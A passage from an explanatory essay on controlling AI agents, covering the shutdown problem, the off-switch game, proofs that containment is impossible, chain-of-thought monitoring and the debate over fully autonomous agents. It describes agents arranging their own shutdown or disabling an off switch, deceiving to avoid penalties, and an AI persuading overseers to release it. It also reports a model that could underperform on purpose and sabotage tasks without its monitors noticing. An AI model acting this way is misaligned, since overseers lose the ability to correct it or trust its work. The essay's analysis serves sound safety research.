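The method can also reward pointless tricks. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a shutdown is 10. The method gives the agent the same score after a shutdown, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. A more capable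 agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever one failed.

Soares and colleagues found no method that met all their requirements. They also doubt that penalties for deception would work, since an agent with a reason to deceive would look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. Even shutdown is hard to define for an agent halfway through a construction job, because halting all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

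The shutdown problem is a toy model in which agents maximise a single explicit score. Today's language models are not given such a score when they do tasks like filing expenses. Their behaviour comes from training and instructions, and they often do stop when a user tells them to. The result shows that competence at a task doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept correction, but it doesn't rule out that a developer could train an agent to do so.

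### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes an agent that would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is valuable for the human, but it isn't sure how valuable the action is.

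If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot never loses by waiting. It gains from waiting whenever it thinks the action could turn out either way. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting alone is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9, because the judge allows the good action and the bad one never happens.

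Now suppose the human approves 97% of good actions and 86.4% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 20 ≈ 7.002

Asking for the human's approval adds almost nothing. It gains 0.272 by stopping some bad actions but loses 0.270 by refusing some good ones, so even a trivial burden from asking would outweigh the net gain of 0.002. The payoffs are invented, and the approval rates come from Anthropic's data on coding, which is a different setting. Those rates also combine ordinary users' approvals of all prompts with paid testers' approvals of dangerous commands.

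A better judge improves the result. At the approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt (86% of legitimate requests and 24% of unsafe ones), deferring would be worth 7.26. That is still much closer to the value of acting alone than to the perfect judge's 9, mainly because refusing good actions also loses value.

The agent's own confidence also matters. With the inattentive judge, deferring raises the expected value only if the agent puts the chance of a bad outcome above about 10%. At an estimate of 30%, deferring raises the value from 1 to about 1.6, but at 5% it lowers the value from 8.5 to about 8.35, so the agent would expect to do better by bypassing the human. An overconfident agent is therefore hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty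 makes it less useful, especially when it has many options.

They give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. This is sensible for a toddler, but it reveals a weakness in the model as a basis for control. An agent that considered its adult overseers incompetent would have the same reason to disable the switch, even if it was wrong about them.

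The model also assumes that the robot aims at what is truly valuable for the human and is only unsure what that is. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty about goals doesn't help if the programmers make a mistake in specifying how the agent should learn them. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and could find out, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

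Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In their game, the robot makes one decision and can learn about its objective only from the human's choice. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

The model's account of human error is also questionable. The imperfect human in the game errs mostly when little is at stake, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality. Under this broader analysis, the robot isn't guaranteed to defer.

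If the harness enforces the earlier rule for when an agent should ask, the agent's opinion of its overseer doesn't matter, which avoids part of this problem. The off-switch game matters once an agent is capable enough to get around the harness.

### Can any procedure recognise every harmful program?

Some limits don't depend on an agent's motives. Imagine a program that checks the even numbers greater than 2 in order and deletes all the user's files if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Deciding whether this short program will ever do harm therefore means solving a famous open problem.

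In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to show that no general procedure can recognise every harmful program either. Their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists, which always gives the right answer in a finite time.
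2. Take any program that runs in isolation and can't hurt anybody, and add a harmful instruction at the end.
3. The combined program does harm only if the original program stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. The harm-checker could therefore determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the harm-checker can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds), they assume such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that total containment is impossible. But they also say approximate methods could, at best, leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That conclusion is much milder than their title suggests.

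*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, accepts the proof but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system does what its specification requires. Developers could also design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs.

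Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. CSER responds that even those problems are not arbitrary, so solving them doesn't require running arbitrary programs. CSER is more convincing on what is possible in principle, but it concedes that complex programs can still have consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

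The proof also doesn't apply to a control that may block some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, which requires a perfect judgment in every case. A sandbox without access to the user's files doesn't need that judgment. It stops the number-checking program from deleting them whatever the answer to the mathematical problem is. It would also stop a program that needed the files for a good reason, making that program less useful.

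Any such guarantee covers only properties that someone can define precisely. A developer could prove that a harness never sends a payment above 500 dollars. Proving that an agent never files a misleading expense claim would require a formal definition of "misleading" and a way to analyse the model as well as the harness. For current agents, this is probably a greater obstacle than Turing's theorem.

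In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) note that ordinary software has no formal guarantee of absolute safety either, yet people run billions of programs and are confident in them for all practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that the theorem will be only a theoretical exercise if nobody ever builds an AI even as generally capable as a person.

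### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further than the computability argument and claims that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method. He points out that nobody has formally established that people can control an artificial general intelligence, let alone a superintelligence. In earlier work that Alfonseca and colleagues cite, he suggested limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers to give it less opportunity to manipulate people, and argued that nobody should ever release it.

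CSER's reply weakens this claim to the extent that the claim depends on the impossibility of verifying programs. The reply doesn't address other routes to losing control, such as an AI persuading its overseers to release it. Control could also still be possible even if no one has proved that it is. Yampolskiy quotes a more hopeful researcher, Chong, who finds it at least plausible that control engineers can contribute to a solution.

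Much of the disagreement depends on the word "fully". Alfonseca, who also doubts that people could fully control a human-level AI, asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but companies still let employees handle money. They reduce the risk to a level they accept by limiting each employee's authority, requiring two signatures for large payments and auditing the accounts.

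The comparison would fail for an agent much more capable than everyone checking it. An accountant can audit a colleague because both understand the books and neither can easily outwit a whole department. Yampolskiy's claim is therefore more worrying for superintelligence than for an expense agent, because the employer can check every expense against a receipt.

### Judging work that the overseer doesn't understand

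Control also fails if the agent submits everything for approval but the overseer can't tell good work from bad. In the off-switch example, such an overseer would approve good and bad actions at the same rate. Deferring to her would be worth 7 if she approved everything, the same as letting the agent act alone, and 3.5 if she approved half of each at random. No approval rate would make deferring to her better than letting the agent act alone, however cooperative the agent was. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the players see only part of the situation.

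This can happen long before superintelligence. A small-business owner may ask an agent to prepare a tax return because she doesn't understand the tax rules. She can check the income figure, but probably not whether the agent has claimed a deduction the law doesn't allow. She could hire an accountant or have another AI model check the return, but then she has to trust that reviewer instead.

Another approach is to check how the agent reached its result. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can search this reasoning for warning signs, such as a plan to hide a mistake. This is often easier than judging the finished work, but it helps only if the written reasoning reveals what matters about the model's behaviour.

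In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring had become harder with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability at most output lengths.

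These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do, not how often it does this unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if a model behaves better while its reasoning becomes less informative, outsiders have less evidence to confirm the improvement. OpenAI calls for auditing methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

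The problem was foreseeable. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Outside experts were also concerned about Astra's design, which uses a technique called looped Transformers. Fortune (2026) reports that several worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow Astra's example and extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

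This limit depends partly on developers, who can choose designs and training methods that keep an agent's reasoning readable. A company that did so alone might fall behind its competitors, so a standard could help. But even perfectly readable reasoning wouldn't help the business owner if the agent misunderstood the tax rules, since she would have no way to recognise the mistake.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

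If control might fail, developers could decline to build the agents that would be hardest to control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose this for systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which functions to use, when and how, but people decide which functions exist. At the fifth, the model creates and runs new code, so people no longer control which functions exist.

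Mitchell and colleagues examine how autonomy affects values such as privacy, safety, security and accuracy, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code might create a security breach that developers never anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that people still partly control.

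They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case shows the value of being able to stop a process before it becomes irreversible. But those people had independent evidence, which someone approving a shell command often lacks.

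It is unclear which agents the proposal would forbid. Claude Code and Codex routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the fifth level. But Codex normally does so inside a sandbox, so it might not count as acting "beyond predefined constraints". Read broadly, the proposal would prohibit products that millions of people already use. Far fewer people would object if it applied only to agents that could escape or override the limits people had set.

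Mitchell and colleagues discuss some arguments for full autonomy. Supporters hope it would help scientists understand human intelligence, compensate for human error, or lead to AI that could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should always keep some control, even over a general intelligence.

The best argument against the proposal is that keeping a person in control can make a system more dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Replacing the person with the reviewer would cede control to a machine but probably reduce harm. Risk also depends on what an agent can access as well as how autonomous it is. And if careful developers don't build these agents, less careful ones may.

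This is a strong argument against requiring human approval for every step and against treating risk as a simple function of autonomy, but a much weaker one for giving up the power to intervene. An employer could let an expense agent work all night without approvals and still be able to revoke its credentials, restore the accounts and change its instructions in the morning. To justify removing that power, supporters of full autonomy would have to show that people's interventions would do more harm than the agent's uncorrected mistakes. That is easy to believe of a toddler in a car, but not of an employer who has a backup of the accounts and a list of the night's payments.
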